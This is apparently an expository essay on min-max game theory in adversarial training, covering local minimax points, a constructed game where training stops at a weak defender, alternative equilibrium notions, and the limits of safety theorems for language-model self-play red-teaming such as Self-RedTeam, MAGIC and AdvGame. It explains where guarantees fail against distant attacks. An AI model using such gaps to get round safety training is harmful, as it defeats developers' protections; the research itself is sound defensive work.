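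They also show that a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy multiplies this lower bound by ten. This growth is slow compared with checking every point of a grid, which takes on the order of 1/ε² evaluations with two variables. If each player has d variables, the grid has about (1/ε)²ᵈ points, far too many to check for a neural network.

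| Result | Allowed choices | What the algorithm can use | What the result rules out for general f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Jointly constrained | A program for f and its slopes | Time polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless PPAD = P |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Jointly constrained | Evaluations of f and its slopes | Polynomially many evaluations |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | Independent, in a hypercube | A program for f and its slopes | Time polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless PPAD = P |
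| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | Independent, in a hypercube | Evaluations of f and its slopes | Polynomially many evaluations |
| Bernasconi and colleagues and Anagnostides and colleagues, June 2026 | Independent, with quadratic f | The formula for f | Time polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless PPAD = P |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | Independent, one variable each | A program for f and its slopes | Time polynomial in the number of digits, unless CLS ⊆ P |
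| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | Independent, one variable each | Evaluations, with no randomness | Fewer than about 1/√ε evaluations |

In the results for many variables, the tolerance ε shrinks as d grows. A developer might accept a fixed tolerance, and Anagnostides and colleagues list that case as an open question for team games.

### Trained networks are not worst cases

By these theorems, every efficient algorithm fails on some game, but it may still succeed on the games people train. The GAN runs of Berard and colleagues, for example, came close to stationary pairs without exponential computation. Similarly, finding a global minimum of a nonconvex function is intractable in general, yet gradient descent routinely brings the training loss of large networks close to zero.

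Several theorems give conditions under which a game is tractable. The simplest condition is that f is concave in y. An algorithm can then solve the attacker's problem efficiently for any defender, and Bernasconi and colleagues note that finding a local solution takes a number of evaluations polynomial in d and 1/ε. Neither perturbation attackers nor policy attackers meet this condition.

In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) assume hidden convexity. The harm may be nonconvex in the weights, but it must be strongly convex in the defender network's outputs and strongly concave in the attacker network's outputs. It has one term for each player alone and a coupling term that is linear in each player's outputs. Gidel and colleagues similarly distinguished a network's weights from what the network represents.

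The hidden structure helps only if small changes in the weights can move the outputs in every direction. The squared norm of a player's gradient is then at least a fixed multiple of what that player could still gain. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under it, a player with zero gradient has nothing left to gain, so stationary points, global minimax points and Nash equilibria coincide.

Their main theorem covers two networks with one hidden layer each, smooth activation functions and random normal starting weights. It assumes that the game has a Nash equilibrium. If the hidden layers are wide enough, GDA with the players taking turns converges exponentially fast to a Nash equilibrium, with high probability. The proof bounds the total distance the weights travel and shows that they stay in the region around their starting point where the outputs can move freely.

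The required width is on the order of n³/d₀, where n is the number of training examples and d₀ is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for the curvature of the loss. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that practical networks have many layers of fixed width and call this the main gap between their setting and practice. They consider their random initialisation close to the usual schemes.

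The GAN experiments of Berard and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds. Under that condition, every stationary pair is a Nash equilibrium, but the generators in these experiments ended at saddle points of their own loss. Those games therefore did not satisfy the condition, at least near the pairs where training ended.

The assumed form of the harm also excludes standard adversarial training of image classifiers, because the perturbation passes through the defender's own network instead of producing a separate output. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis have a theorem for players who choose inputs to fixed networks, but it applies to networks with random weights, not trained ones.

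A single exchange between language models comes closer to the assumed form. The expected harm is the sum, over all prompts and replies, of the prompt's probability times the reply's probability times the judge's score. This sum is linear in each player's probabilities, and penalties for drifting from a reference model can add the required curvature. However, each model would have to output a probability for every possible text, and a language model is very different from a network with one hidden layer.

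*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) studies two-layer networks, and its results hold for any width and any initial weights. The usual loss is an upper bound on the error rate, so an attacker can raise it without causing a mistake. The paper instead has the attacker maximise a lower bound on the error rate, obtained by reflecting the loss about the origin.

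When the classifier is right by a margin of 10, the slope of the usual logistic loss is about 0.00005, so an attack that follows it hardly moves. The slope of the reflected loss at the same margin is almost 1. Using the reflected loss, Mianjy and Arora prove that the gradient attack converges, and they bound the number of steps for the whole of adversarial training.

The bound on the entire training process requires linearly separable data, meaning that some weighted sum of the input values is positive for one class and negative for the other. A linear classifier could already sort such data without error, at least before any attack. Photographs of cats and dogs are harder to separate by their pixel values.

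Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, come closest to the training loop for images. Their main theorem covers networks of rectified linear units with any number of layers, and it allows any attack algorithm A. Write f_A(x) for the loss when A attacks the defender x. If the network is wide enough, then after on the order of R²H²/ε² steps, with high probability,

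min over t of f_A(xₜ) ≤ min over x near x₀ of φ(x) + ε.

Here H is the number of trained layers, x₀ is the starting point, and R sets how far from x₀ the weights may go. The algorithm pulls them back if they go farther.

The proof uses the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point. With the attack held fixed, the loss is then almost convex in the weights. The attack changes from step to step, so the defender faces a sequence of nearly convex losses chosen by an opponent. Gradient descent on such a sequence does almost as well on average as any fixed defender x* near the start would have done against the same attacks. The loss of x* under those attacks is at most φ(x*), which gives the right-hand side. The proof does not require A to find a good attack, or even to respond continuously to the weights.

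The width must be at least on the order of R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷. With H = 3 trained layers, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer, ignoring constants. Gao and colleagues also prove that robustness requires extra capacity. To fit any n examples robustly, a class of classifiers needs a VC dimension (a measure of capacity) of at least the order of n times the input dimension, whereas some networks with only about n weights can fit n unperturbed examples. This result supports the common finding that adversarial training needs wider networks, but it does not show that they must be nearly as wide as the theorem requires.

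Even with sufficient width, the inequality bounds only the loss from the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues explain that if this attack is projected gradient ascent, the theorem guarantees that projected gradient ascent cannot successfully attack the trained network, provided that some nearby defender has a low worst-case loss. The theorem also holds if A leaves every image unchanged, but it then guarantees only that the network does well on clean images, and φ(xₜ) may be as high as it would be without adversarial training.

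## What a local minimax point guarantees

Suppose that a run does stop at a local minimax point (x*,y*) and that the developer releases x*. Of the two inequalities in the definition, only the left-hand one concerns the people who then attack x*. It means that there is some distance r > 0 such that

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) for every allowed y within r of y*.

Jin and colleagues' definition sets no minimum for r. The right-hand inequality compares x* with nearby defenders. The developer can infer from it that small changes to the weights won't help, but not how x* fares against a distant attack. A local Nash equilibrium has the same left-hand inequality, so it gives the same protection.

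### A defender that looks safe

How bad can a distant attack be? Let the harm be

f(x,y) = x² − y² + (1 − x)y³/2,

with x between −1 and 1 and y between −1 and 4. At (0,0) both slopes are zero, A is 2, B is −2 and C is 0. The pair is therefore a strict local Nash equilibrium, meaning one that passes the curvature test with room to spare, and it attracts GDA at every step ratio. The logged harm there is 0.

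| Attack y | Harm against x = 0 | Harm against x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 5 (not allowed) | 37.5 | 6.5 |

For any fixed defender x, the best attack is either y = 0, with harm x², or y = 4, with harm x² + 16 − 32x. The worst-case loss φ(x) is therefore 16 at x = 0, falls to its minimum of 0.25 at x = 0.5, and rises after that. Training stops at x = 0, where the worst-case loss is 64 times the minimum, although the logged loss is slightly lower there than at x = 0.5.

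An attacker who stays near y = 0 won't find the stronger attack at y = 4. With x fixed at 0, no attack up to y = 2 does more harm than y = 0. Gradient ascent returns to 0 from any starting point below y = 4/3 and climbs to 4 from any starting point above it.

Starting the run with a strong attack doesn't prevent this outcome. For example, if GDA uses equal steps with η = 0.1 and starts from x = 0.5 and y = 3, the first step moves the defender to x = 1, where large values of y don't help the attacker. The attacker then moves back towards y = 0, the defender moves back towards x = 0 in response, and the run converges to (0,0), where y = 3 would be an effective attack again.

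The best defender, x = 0.5, is not part of any local minimax point. Attacks 0 and 4 do equally well against it, but the slope in x is 1 for attack 0 and −31 for attack 4, so gradient descent against either attack moves the defender away from 0.5. The game's only local minimax point is (0,0).

Tests at the pair itself cannot determine the size of r. Replacing the 2 under y³ with any positive number r below 4 does not change the slopes or second derivatives at (0,0). But attacks then start to succeed just beyond y = r, and φ(0) becomes 64/r − 16, which is 624 when r = 0.1.

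A lower limit on r requires information about how f behaves farther out. Suppose that the harm curves downwards from y* at a rate of at least β in every direction, and that this curvature changes by at most M per unit of distance. At a distance d from y*, the harm can then have changed by at most

−βd²/2 + Md³/6,

which is not positive as long as d ≤ 3β/M. In the example β is 2 and M is 3, so the formula gives 2, exactly the true radius. For a neural network, nobody has a useful value of M that holds across all allowed attacks. If the attacker has flat directions, β is 0 and the formula gives no radius at all.

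### What continuity gives without optimality

There is a bound that covers distant attacks as well. Suppose that f(x*,y) changes by at most L per unit of distance in y, and that the straight line from y* to y stays within the allowed set. Along that line the harm can rise by at most L for each unit travelled, so

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) + L‖y − y*‖.

In the example, the slope in y against x = 0 is 1.5y² − 2y. It is steepest at y = 4, where it equals 16, so L = 16. The bound on the harm from the attack y = 4 is therefore 0 + 16 × 4 = 64, while the true harm is 16.

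The argument doesn't depend on y* being a local best attack, so it gives a bound from any starting point. From y = 1, where the harm is −0.5, the bound is −0.5 + 16 × 3 = 47.5. From y = 4/3, the bottom of the dip, it is about 42. Both bounds are tighter than the one from the local maximum because these points are closer to y = 4 and have lower harm.

Local optimality improves the bound only if the radius r within which it holds is known. Within r of y*, the harm is no greater than at y*. It can exceed that value only beyond r, so the bound on the increase falls from L‖y − y*‖ to L(‖y − y*‖ − r). With r = 2, the bound at y = 4 drops from 64 to 32.

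When the harm is a judge's score between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once L‖y − y*‖ exceeds 1 − f(x*,y*), since no score can be higher than 1. When the attacker is a policy that writes prompts, one also has to choose how to measure the distance between policies, because two networks with very different weights may produce the same prompts.

### When the guarantee becomes global

The local guarantee extends to every allowed attack if every local maximum of f(x*,y) in y is also a global maximum. Since y* is a local maximum by definition, it is then a best attack on x*, and φ(x*) equals the logged harm. This condition only has to hold for x*, the defender that training produced. Theorem 23 of Jin and colleagues, which gives conditions under which a global minimax point is also a local one, assumes it for every defender.

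Under the same condition, x* is also a local minimum of φ. This is because y* remains the best attack on x* at every radius, so the result of Zhang and colleagues on larger radii applies even when the radius covers all of Y. But x* need not be a global minimum of φ. For example, if f(x,y) = u(x) − y², every local minimum of u gives a local minimax point at y = 0, even if u is much lower elsewhere.

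The condition holds if f is concave in y. Jin and colleagues also point to several machine-learning problems, including low-rank matrix recovery, for which researchers have proved that every local optimum is as good as the global one. Nobody has proved this for attacks on a trained deep network.

A weaker version, which assumes only that every local maximum comes within η of the highest one, may be more realistic. It guarantees that φ(x*) is at most f(x*,y*) + η. Mądry and colleagues found nearly equal maxima around images, which would make η small, but only if the maxima that gradient ascent never reached are no higher. In the constructed game, the two local maxima against x = 0 have heights 0 and 16, so η is 16 and the bound is not useful.

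### Three ways out of the neighbourhood

An attacker who does better than y* against x* must have left the neighbourhood in which y* is best. The attacker can leave it in three ways, which have different implications for what the developer may have claimed.

| How the attacker leaves | Example against x = 0 | Does it refute a global minimax claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Same search method, another starting point in Y | Gradient ascent from y = 1.5 climbs to y = 4, with harm 16 | Yes |
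| Another search method in Y | Trying every whole number from −1 to 4 finds y = 4 | Yes |
| An attack outside Y | y = 5 does a harm of 37.5 | No |

None of these attacks refutes the claim that (0,0) is a local minimax point. That claim was true all along and never covered them.

A global minimax claim covers every attack in Y, so a single better attack in Y refutes it, no matter how the attacker found it. An attack outside Y does not refute the claim. For example, the defender x = 0.5 has the lowest worst-case loss for attacks up to 4, even though the attack y = 5 gives it a loss of 6.5. If the developer extends Y to include 5, the best defender moves to x = 0.6, with a worst-case loss of 0.36.

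The remedy also depends on whether the attack lay inside Y. If it did, the training search was too weak, and the developer can search more thoroughly, for instance by restarting the attacker from many points, or can try to prove a bound on φ without relying on search. If the attack lay outside Y, no search of Y could have found it, and the developer has to redefine the game.

The boundary of Y is sharp for images. With ε = 8, a perturbation that changes one pixel by 9 is outside the ball. The boundary is harder to draw for a policy attacker, because a language model gives nearly any text some probability, and different weights could make a particular prompt very likely. So a successful prompt written by a person may well be one that some attacker in Y would write, in which case it counts against a global claim. If the attacker must stay close to a reference model, a string of random characters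 is probably outside Y.

### Giving the attacker a longer reach

Writing a fixed radius into the definition would repair this, but it creates two other problems, which Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020) explain in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*. Daskalakis and colleagues, for example, require that neither player can gain more than ε by moving up to δ. A small δ allows pairs at which the attacker is at a minimum, and a larger δ may leave no solution. In the game sin(x + y) with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, one of the players can always gain at least 0.001, so no solution exists.

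Other definitions do not fix the radius and let the attacker choose replies farther from y*. Allowing farther replies in the left-hand inequality strengthens the guarantee for the released defender x*, because y* must beat more attacks on it. Allowing them in the right-hand inequality can also raise the other defenders' worst-case loss, which makes the condition easier for x* to meet.

*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) introduced the calm local minimax point. In Ma and Ye's form of the definition, the attacker can move up to a constant κ times as far from y* as the defender moves from x*. A large κ therefore lets the attacker move far against other defenders. When the defender stays at x*, the attacker's allowed move is 0, so x* is still protected only by y* being a local maximum.

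Evtushenko's 1974 definition, Farnia and Ozdaglar's proximal equilibrium, and Mangoubi and Vishnoi's greedy adversarial equilibrium also extend the reach of the guarantee, each in a different way.

| Definition | Attacks on x* that it covers | When such a pair exists | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimax | Those within an unknown radius of y* | Not always | Gradient methods can miss it |
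| Evtushenko | Those in a neighbourhood of unknown size | Whenever a global minimax point exists | Information near the pair cannot confirm it |
| Proximal, with λ > 0 | All of Y | Not always; proved for some Wasserstein GANs | y* must be a global best attack |
| Greedy | Those that a climb from y* can reach | For every bounded, sufficiently smooth f without constraints | Many attack searches, using second derivatives |

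As Jin and colleagues restate it, Evtushenko's definition accepts (x*,y*) if it is a global minimax point of the game restricted to some neighbourhood W of the pair. This means that no attack in W causes x* a higher loss than y* does, and no defender in W has a lower worst-case loss over the attacks in W. Every global minimax point qualifies because W can be the whole game, and every local minimax point qualifies because W can be tiny. In the constructed game, (0,0) qualifies if W contains only attacks up to y = 2, and (0.5,0) qualifies if W is the whole game. Both points therefore meet the definition, although the defender's worst-case loss over the whole game is 16 at (0,0) and 0.25 at (0.5,0).

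It is also hard to check. The pair (0.5,0) qualifies only because of the attack at y = 4. Without attacks above 3, the defender could safely move towards 0 until x = 1/3, and (0.5,0) would no longer qualify, even though nothing near it had changed. Jin and colleagues subtract 0.03x² from the earlier game 0.2xy − cos y. In the new game, the pair (0,−π) still meets Evtushenko's definition but fails both derivative tests for a local minimax point. Its Schur complement is −0.02, and it is not stationary, so gradient training will not stop there.

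### Proximal equilibria

Farnia and Ozdaglar let the attacker adjust as far as it likes but charge it for the distance. In the notation used here, they replace f by

f_λ(x,y) = max over y′ ∈ Y of [f(x,y′) − (λ/2)‖y′ − y‖²],

and call a Nash equilibrium of this new game a λ-proximal equilibrium. They prove that (x*,y*) is one exactly when, for every allowed x and y,

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ max over y′ ∈ Y of [f(x,y′) − (λ/2)‖y′ − y*‖²].

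The left-hand side covers every attack in Y. Since the penalty is never negative, the right-hand side is at most φ(x), so every proximal equilibrium is a global minimax point. When λ = 0, the attacker can adjust without penalty, and the proximal equilibria are exactly the global minimax points. As λ grows, fewer pairs qualify, and in the limit only Nash equilibria remain.

This is as strong a guarantee as a developer could want within Y, but the equilibrium may not exist. In the constructed game, with ordinary distance in y, no equilibrium exists for any λ above 0. The only candidates are (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 4). Suppose λ = 0.1 and the defender moves from the first candidate to x = 0.48. Switching from y = 0 to y = 4 would raise the harm by 0.64 but carry a penalty of 0.8, so the attacker stays at y = 0. The defender gains because the harm falls from 0.25 to about 0.23. At (0.5, 4), the defender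 gains by increasing x slightly.

For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that proximal equilibria exist under certain conditions. They measure the distance between two discriminators by how much their slopes differ, averaged over the real data. In the second-order version with transport cost (η/2)‖s − s′‖², where s and s′ are two samples, the best generator and its best discriminator form a 1/η-proximal equilibrium if the set of optimal discriminators is convex. In the first-order version, they form an η-proximal equilibrium under two conditions. The main one is that the optimal transport map from the real data to the generated samples moves every data point by at least η/2, and the other is a further convexity condition.

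The inner maximisation is easy only when λ is large. For ordinary distance, the condition is that λ exceeds the largest curvature of f in y. The penalty then makes the attacker's problem concave, with a single solution that gradient ascent can find. In the constructed game this requires λ > 22, but an equilibrium exists only at λ = 0.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also repeated the experiment in which they froze a trained discriminator and kept training the generator, but this time they let the discriminator take 50 optimiser steps in response to each new generator, with λ = 0.1. The loss changed little and the pictures kept their quality. They say this is consistent with a local version of the proximal equilibrium. Since the discriminator started each response from its trained weights, the test could easily have missed a much better discriminator far from those weights.

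They then trained GANs on the proximal objective from the start, with 20 discriminator steps for each inner problem. On CIFAR10, the Inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied the pictures are, rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points across the four settings they tested. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 4.23, came in the setting where ordinary training had done worst.

### Greedy adversarial equilibria

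Mangoubi and Vishnoi let the attacker move any distance but restrict the path it takes. A greedy path starts at the current attack y and continues only while the harm rises faster than ε or curves upwards by more than √(Mε), where M bounds how fast the second derivatives of f change. The curvature condition lets the attacker leave a saddle point or a local minimum of the harm, where the slope is zero. The greedy maximum G(x,y) is the highest harm that any greedy path from y can reach against x.

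At a greedy adversarial equilibrium, y* is an approximate local maximum against x*, meaning that the slope is at most ε and no direction curves upwards by more than √(Mε). The defender x* is an approximate local minimum of G(x,y*). The second condition needs some care, because G can jump. In the authors' example,

f(x,y) = cos(x + y)·sin(2x + 2y) − exp(−x²),

a tiny change in x can put the attacker on the slope of a different hill, which raises the greedy maximum by 0.77. They therefore cap G at its value at x* and average it over small random changes of x, with standard deviation σ, before taking slopes.

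The approximate conditions on y* imply an explicit radius, which the local minimax definition does not. Within a distance of √(ε/M) of y*, the attacker can gain at most (5/3)ε^(3/2)/√M. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the radius is 0.1 and the gain is less than 0.002. Beyond that radius, the guarantee depends on how the attacker searches.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi argue that their model makes the defender robust to a wider range of attackers than models that confine the attacker to a small ball, because a greedy path can be of any length. That is true when the defender compares x* with other defenders. Against x*, however, no greedy path leaves y*, so allowing long paths gives no protection from an attacker who starts elsewhere. They prove that for bounded f every local Nash equilibrium is also a greedy equilibrium once σ is small enough. By the same reasoning, (0,0) is a greedy equilibrium of the constructed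 game. A greedy attacker at y = 0 cannot leave that point, whatever x the defender chooses, so G(x,0) = x², which is smallest at x = 0, and φ(0) is still 16.

One of their examples has two greedy equilibria with the same defender, x = 0. When the attack is y = 2, the loss is about 1 and the pair is a global minimax point. When the attack is y = −2, the loss is only about 0.2. The defender is the best available in both cases, but a developer who reached the second pair would underestimate the defender's worst-case loss by about 0.8.

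The point remains an equilibrium if the attacker may also use noisy gradient ascent or another randomised method, provided that the method stops once it reaches an approximate local maximum. Simulated annealing doesn't stop there, because it sometimes accepts a worse attack to get past a dip. Mangoubi and Vishnoi acknowledge that such an attacker may raise the harm at x* by more than at neighbouring defenders, so the defender would gain by moving. This happens at (0,0), where simulated annealing can cross the dip at y = 4/3, which is only about 0.6 deep, and reach y = 4. The defender would then gain by increasing x.

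A greedy equilibrium exists for every ε > 0 and every small enough σ if f is bounded, its second derivatives change at a bounded rate, and neither player has constraints. From any starting point, an algorithm finds one with probability at least 9/10, using a number of evaluations polynomial in the number of variables, 1/ε, 1/σ, M and the bound on f. A local minimax point need not exist under the same conditions. Mangoubi and Vishnoi show this by repeatedly reflecting the game y² − 2xy across the edges of its square to fill the plane, then smoothing the creases.

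The algorithm works because a certain quantity decreases in every round, whereas GDA has no such quantity. This quantity, h(x,y), is the harm f at the approximate local maximum the attacker reaches by climbing from its current attack y. The defender accepts a new x only if h is lower by at least a fixed amount after the attacker has climbed again. The attacker then moves to the new maximum, which leaves h unchanged because it can't climb any further from there. Since f is bounded, h can fall only a finite number of times before the defender has no acceptable moves left. At that point, the pair is a greedy equilibrium.

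This doesn't contradict the hardness results for min-max problems, which concern a different kind of solution in games with constraints. Because the theorem assumes no constraints, it does not directly cover perturbations restricted to a ball. If both networks are smooth, the theorem better fits a policy attacker with a score between 0 and 1, because the attacker's weights have no hard limits.

The algorithm still requires too much computation for large networks. The attacker needs the second derivatives of f in its own weights. The defender cannot use gradients because G may be discontinuous, so it tries random changes to its weights to estimate a direction. Each trial requires a new climb by the attacker. In the simplified version of the algorithm, with M and the bound on f both equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, a single climb can take 1,600 steps. Mangoubi and Vishnoi did not try to make the polynomial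 small. They mention a later variant for GANs that uses only gradients and made training more stable, but it also accepts pairs at which the attacker is at a local minimum of the harm.

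## Safety theorems for language-model self-play

A local minimax point protects a released model only against attacks near the one seen in training. Yet two research groups have proved theorems that guarantee safe replies to every prompt. Liu and colleagues proved theirs for Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. They showed in Theorem 1 that, at a Nash equilibrium, the reward model that judges the exchange scores the defender's reply to any prompt as safe. Wen and colleagues proved a stronger version for MAGIC, which trains two separate models.

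### The proof of Theorem 1

An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality. As before, the harm is minus the score. Write f(x,p) for the average harm when the attacker always sends prompt p to the defender x. An attacker y that sends each prompt p with probability y(p) then does an average harm of

f(x,y) = Σ y(p) f(x,p),

where the sum runs over all prompts.

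The proof's only assumption about the reward model is that a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because most reward models rate helpfulness as well as harmfulness, so a refusal rates as safe but unhelpful.

Suppose that (x*,y*) is a Nash equilibrium but that x* gives an unsafe reply to some prompt p, so f(x*,p) = 1. The attacker is free to send p every time. At an equilibrium it can't gain by doing so, which means that y* already does a harm of at least 1. The defender is free to refuse everything, and this defender, x_R, suffers a harm of 0 from every prompt. Since the defender can't gain by switching to x_R either,

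1 = f(x*,p) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x_R,y*) = 0.

This is impossible, so no such prompt exists.

Each inequality relies on a drastic change by one player. The attacker replaces all its other prompts with p, and the defender replaces all its other replies with a refusal.

The theorem alone doesn't ensure that a model is useful, because a defender that refuses everything satisfies its conclusion. If the defender's replies are random, the argument limits only their average harm, as Wen and colleagues point out. For example, the theorem allows a defender that answers some prompt unsafely a third of the time and scores 0.5 otherwise, since its average score is 0. An attacker who can try the same prompt many times needs only one bad reply. The theorem, like any of this kind, also relies on the judge scoring replies correctly.

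### The same proof at a local minimax point

The proof needs only a global minimax point, not a Nash equilibrium. At such a point, x* has the lowest worst-case loss of all defenders, including x_R, whose worst-case loss is 0. So φ(x*) ≤ 0, and no prompt causes positive harm on average.

At a local minimax point both inequalities can fail.

| Step | Nash equilibrium | Global minimax point | Local minimax point |
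|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal does a harm of 0 | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Always sending p does no more harm than y* | True | True | Known only if that attacker is close to y* |
| Refusing everything is no better than x* | True with the attack held at y* | True when comparing worst cases | Known only if x_R is close to x* |
| No prompt does more than 0 harm on average | Follows | Follows | Does not follow |

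An attacker network that writes varied prompts normally has parameters far from those of one that writes a single prompt, and a helpful model is similarly far from one that refuses everything. Local minimax points and local Nash equilibria are defined using only small parameter changes, so neither condition rules out a player doing better by switching to such a distant network.

The defender's half of the argument serves only to show that f(x*,y*) is at most 0, so a developer can replace it by reading that value from the training log. The attacker's half has no such substitute, because to conclude anything about a prompt that the attacker didn't send, the developer must know that switching to it would not have helped the attacker.

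### The limits that the authors state

Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training converges to one. The theorem also covers only the zero-sum part of the reward, which scores harmfulness and refusals. In training, both players earn a further reward for writing their reasoning and answer in the required format. The attacker's task is to rewrite requests called seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless, and it earns another reward for preserving each seed's intent.

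The appendix treats the extra rewards as soft versions of constraints. The attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. According to Liu and colleagues, Theorem 1 then applies "verbatim" to the constrained game.

The constraints appear to forbid both changes that the proof relies on. An attacker that always sends one harmful prompt p no longer produces harmless ones, and a defender that refuses everything refuses harmless requests. The proof can still work for harmful prompts if the attacker sends p only when its seed is harmful, and the defender refuses only harmful prompts and leaves its other replies unchanged. This version requires a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is much of what safety training is meant to teach.

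Soft penalties also differ from constraints. Liu and colleagues cite a standard result that the resulting error is bounded when the penalties are large enough. They infer that theirs are large enough from the defender's rate of harmless replies, which settles near 100% during training, and from its improvement on benchmarks. That rate measures the defender against the attacker it trained with, so it would also settle near 100% at a local minimax point with a high worst-case loss.

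### A best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues use the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This is stricter than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where the defender may reply badly to an unsent prompt as long as the attacker wouldn't gain by sending it.

The theorem assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0, so the highest available score for any prompt is also at least 0. A defender that maximizes its average score can choose randomly, but only among replies with the highest score, because any chance of giving a lower-scoring reply would reduce the average. So every reply it might give is safe, not just safe on average.

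The fallback exists under the rewards that MAGIC uses. A harmless reply earns 1 and a harmful one loses 1. The defender earns another 0.5 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses 0.5 for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request therefore still scores 0.5 in total.

This proof doesn't use the attacker. The theorem assumes that the defender already replies perfectly to every prompt and concludes that its replies are safe, so nearly all the difficulty is in satisfying the assumption. A language model can't satisfy it exactly, because it gives every possible text some probability unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely words. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable, and they train the defender on prompts that the current attacker writes rather than on every possible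 prompt.

### An equilibrium without a safety theorem

AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' system, has no comparable theorem. Its attacker rewrites harmful and harmless seeds, as in Self-RedTeam, but its reward is not simply the negative of the defender's. The attacker is trained to make the defender comply on harmful seeds and deflect on harmless ones, where deflecting means offering safe, related information instead of an answer. The defender is trained to do the reverse. A judge compares outputs in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, and rejects rewrites that change the seed's meaning.

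Each player also has a penalty of β times its KL divergence from a reference model. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an attacker y and a reference attacker y_ref, it is the average of ln(y(p)/y_ref(p)) over the prompts y sends, in nats.

Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if each policy is a table with a separate probability for every text. The penalty then gives the defender a unique best policy for each prompt, in which the probability of a reply a is proportional to

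x_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β),

where x_ref(a) is its probability under the reference model and R(a) is its reward. Given that defender, the attacker has a unique best policy of the same form.

At this equilibrium, harmful replies are rare but still possible. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to a harmful reply and a good one, and the good reply's reward is higher by 1. With the paper's β of 0.1, the harmful reply is then about 1/22,000 as likely as the good one.

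The best defender in this derivation also depends on the seed, which the real defender never sees. Paulus and colleagues note that the real defender must infer from the prompt whether the request is harmful. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker uses each, so the defender's problem can't be solved independently of the attacker's, although the argument assumes it can.

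### Who moves first, and with whose weights

The formulas for the three systems have different orders of play. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, the attacker commits first, which doesn't affect Theorem 1 but matters at a local solution. At a local minimax point of this formula as written, the defender would be at a local best reply to y*, but the attacker might still gain from a small change against x*. A company that releases x* needs the attacker to be at a local best reply to x* instead.

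Wen and colleagues also have the attacker move first. This order would be harmless if the defender gave a best reply to every prompt, since such a defender also has the lowest possible worst-case loss. In practice they alternate between the two models, starting with the defender, and train each for 15 steps while the other is frozen. Both players get the same number of updates, but the convergence results for local minimax points require the attacker to learn much faster than the defender.

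In AdvGame, neither player leads. Each maximises its own objective while holding the other's current policy fixed, and both update in the same step. The attacker still has slight foresight. The judge compares two attacks by the better of the defender's two replies to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender.

Self-RedTeam differs from the other two in using one set of weights, θ, for both roles, with an instruction telling the model which role to play. This saves memory, but then neither player can generally change while the other stays fixed, as the definitions of Nash equilibrium and local minimax point require. The weights move in the direction

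−∇ₓf(θ,θ) + ∇ᵧf(θ,θ),

apart from any scaling of the two roles. This sum can be zero when neither slope is. In the game f(x,y) = x + y, for example, both slopes are 1, so the two updates cancel for every θ and training stands still, although each player could gain by moving alone. A shared network that has stopped changing may therefore not be at a stationary point of the game at all.

A large network may be able to keep the attacker and defender roles mostly apart. Liu and colleagues normalise each role's rewards separately, and found this critical for learning from opposite signals. Wen and colleagues object to sharing one network between the roles because they expect the opposing goals to produce conflicting updates. Paulus and colleagues also object, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

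### Small changes in probability

There is a good argument in favour of these theorems. If the players choose probabilities directly instead of weights, local optimality is enough.

With the defender fixed, the harm f(x*,y) = Σ y(p) f(x*,p) is linear in the attacker's probabilities. Suppose the attacker y* imitates some other attacker y with a small probability t and otherwise behaves as before. The harm becomes

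(1 − t) f(x*,y*) + t f(x*,y).

If y did more harm than y*, this mixture would too, however small t is. An attacker that can't gain by a small change in its probabilities therefore can't gain by any change. The same holds for the defender, because harm is linear in the probabilities of its replies to each prompt. So every local Nash equilibrium over unrestricted distributions is a global one, and Theorem 1 applies to it.

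The argument extends to local minimax points if there are finitely many possible texts. By the same reasoning, y* is a best attack on x*, so x* is a local minimum of the worst-case loss φ. Since φ is the maximum of functions that are linear in the defender's probabilities, it is convex, and its local minima are global. A local minimax point over distributions is therefore a global minimax point, and no prompt causes more than 0 harm on average.

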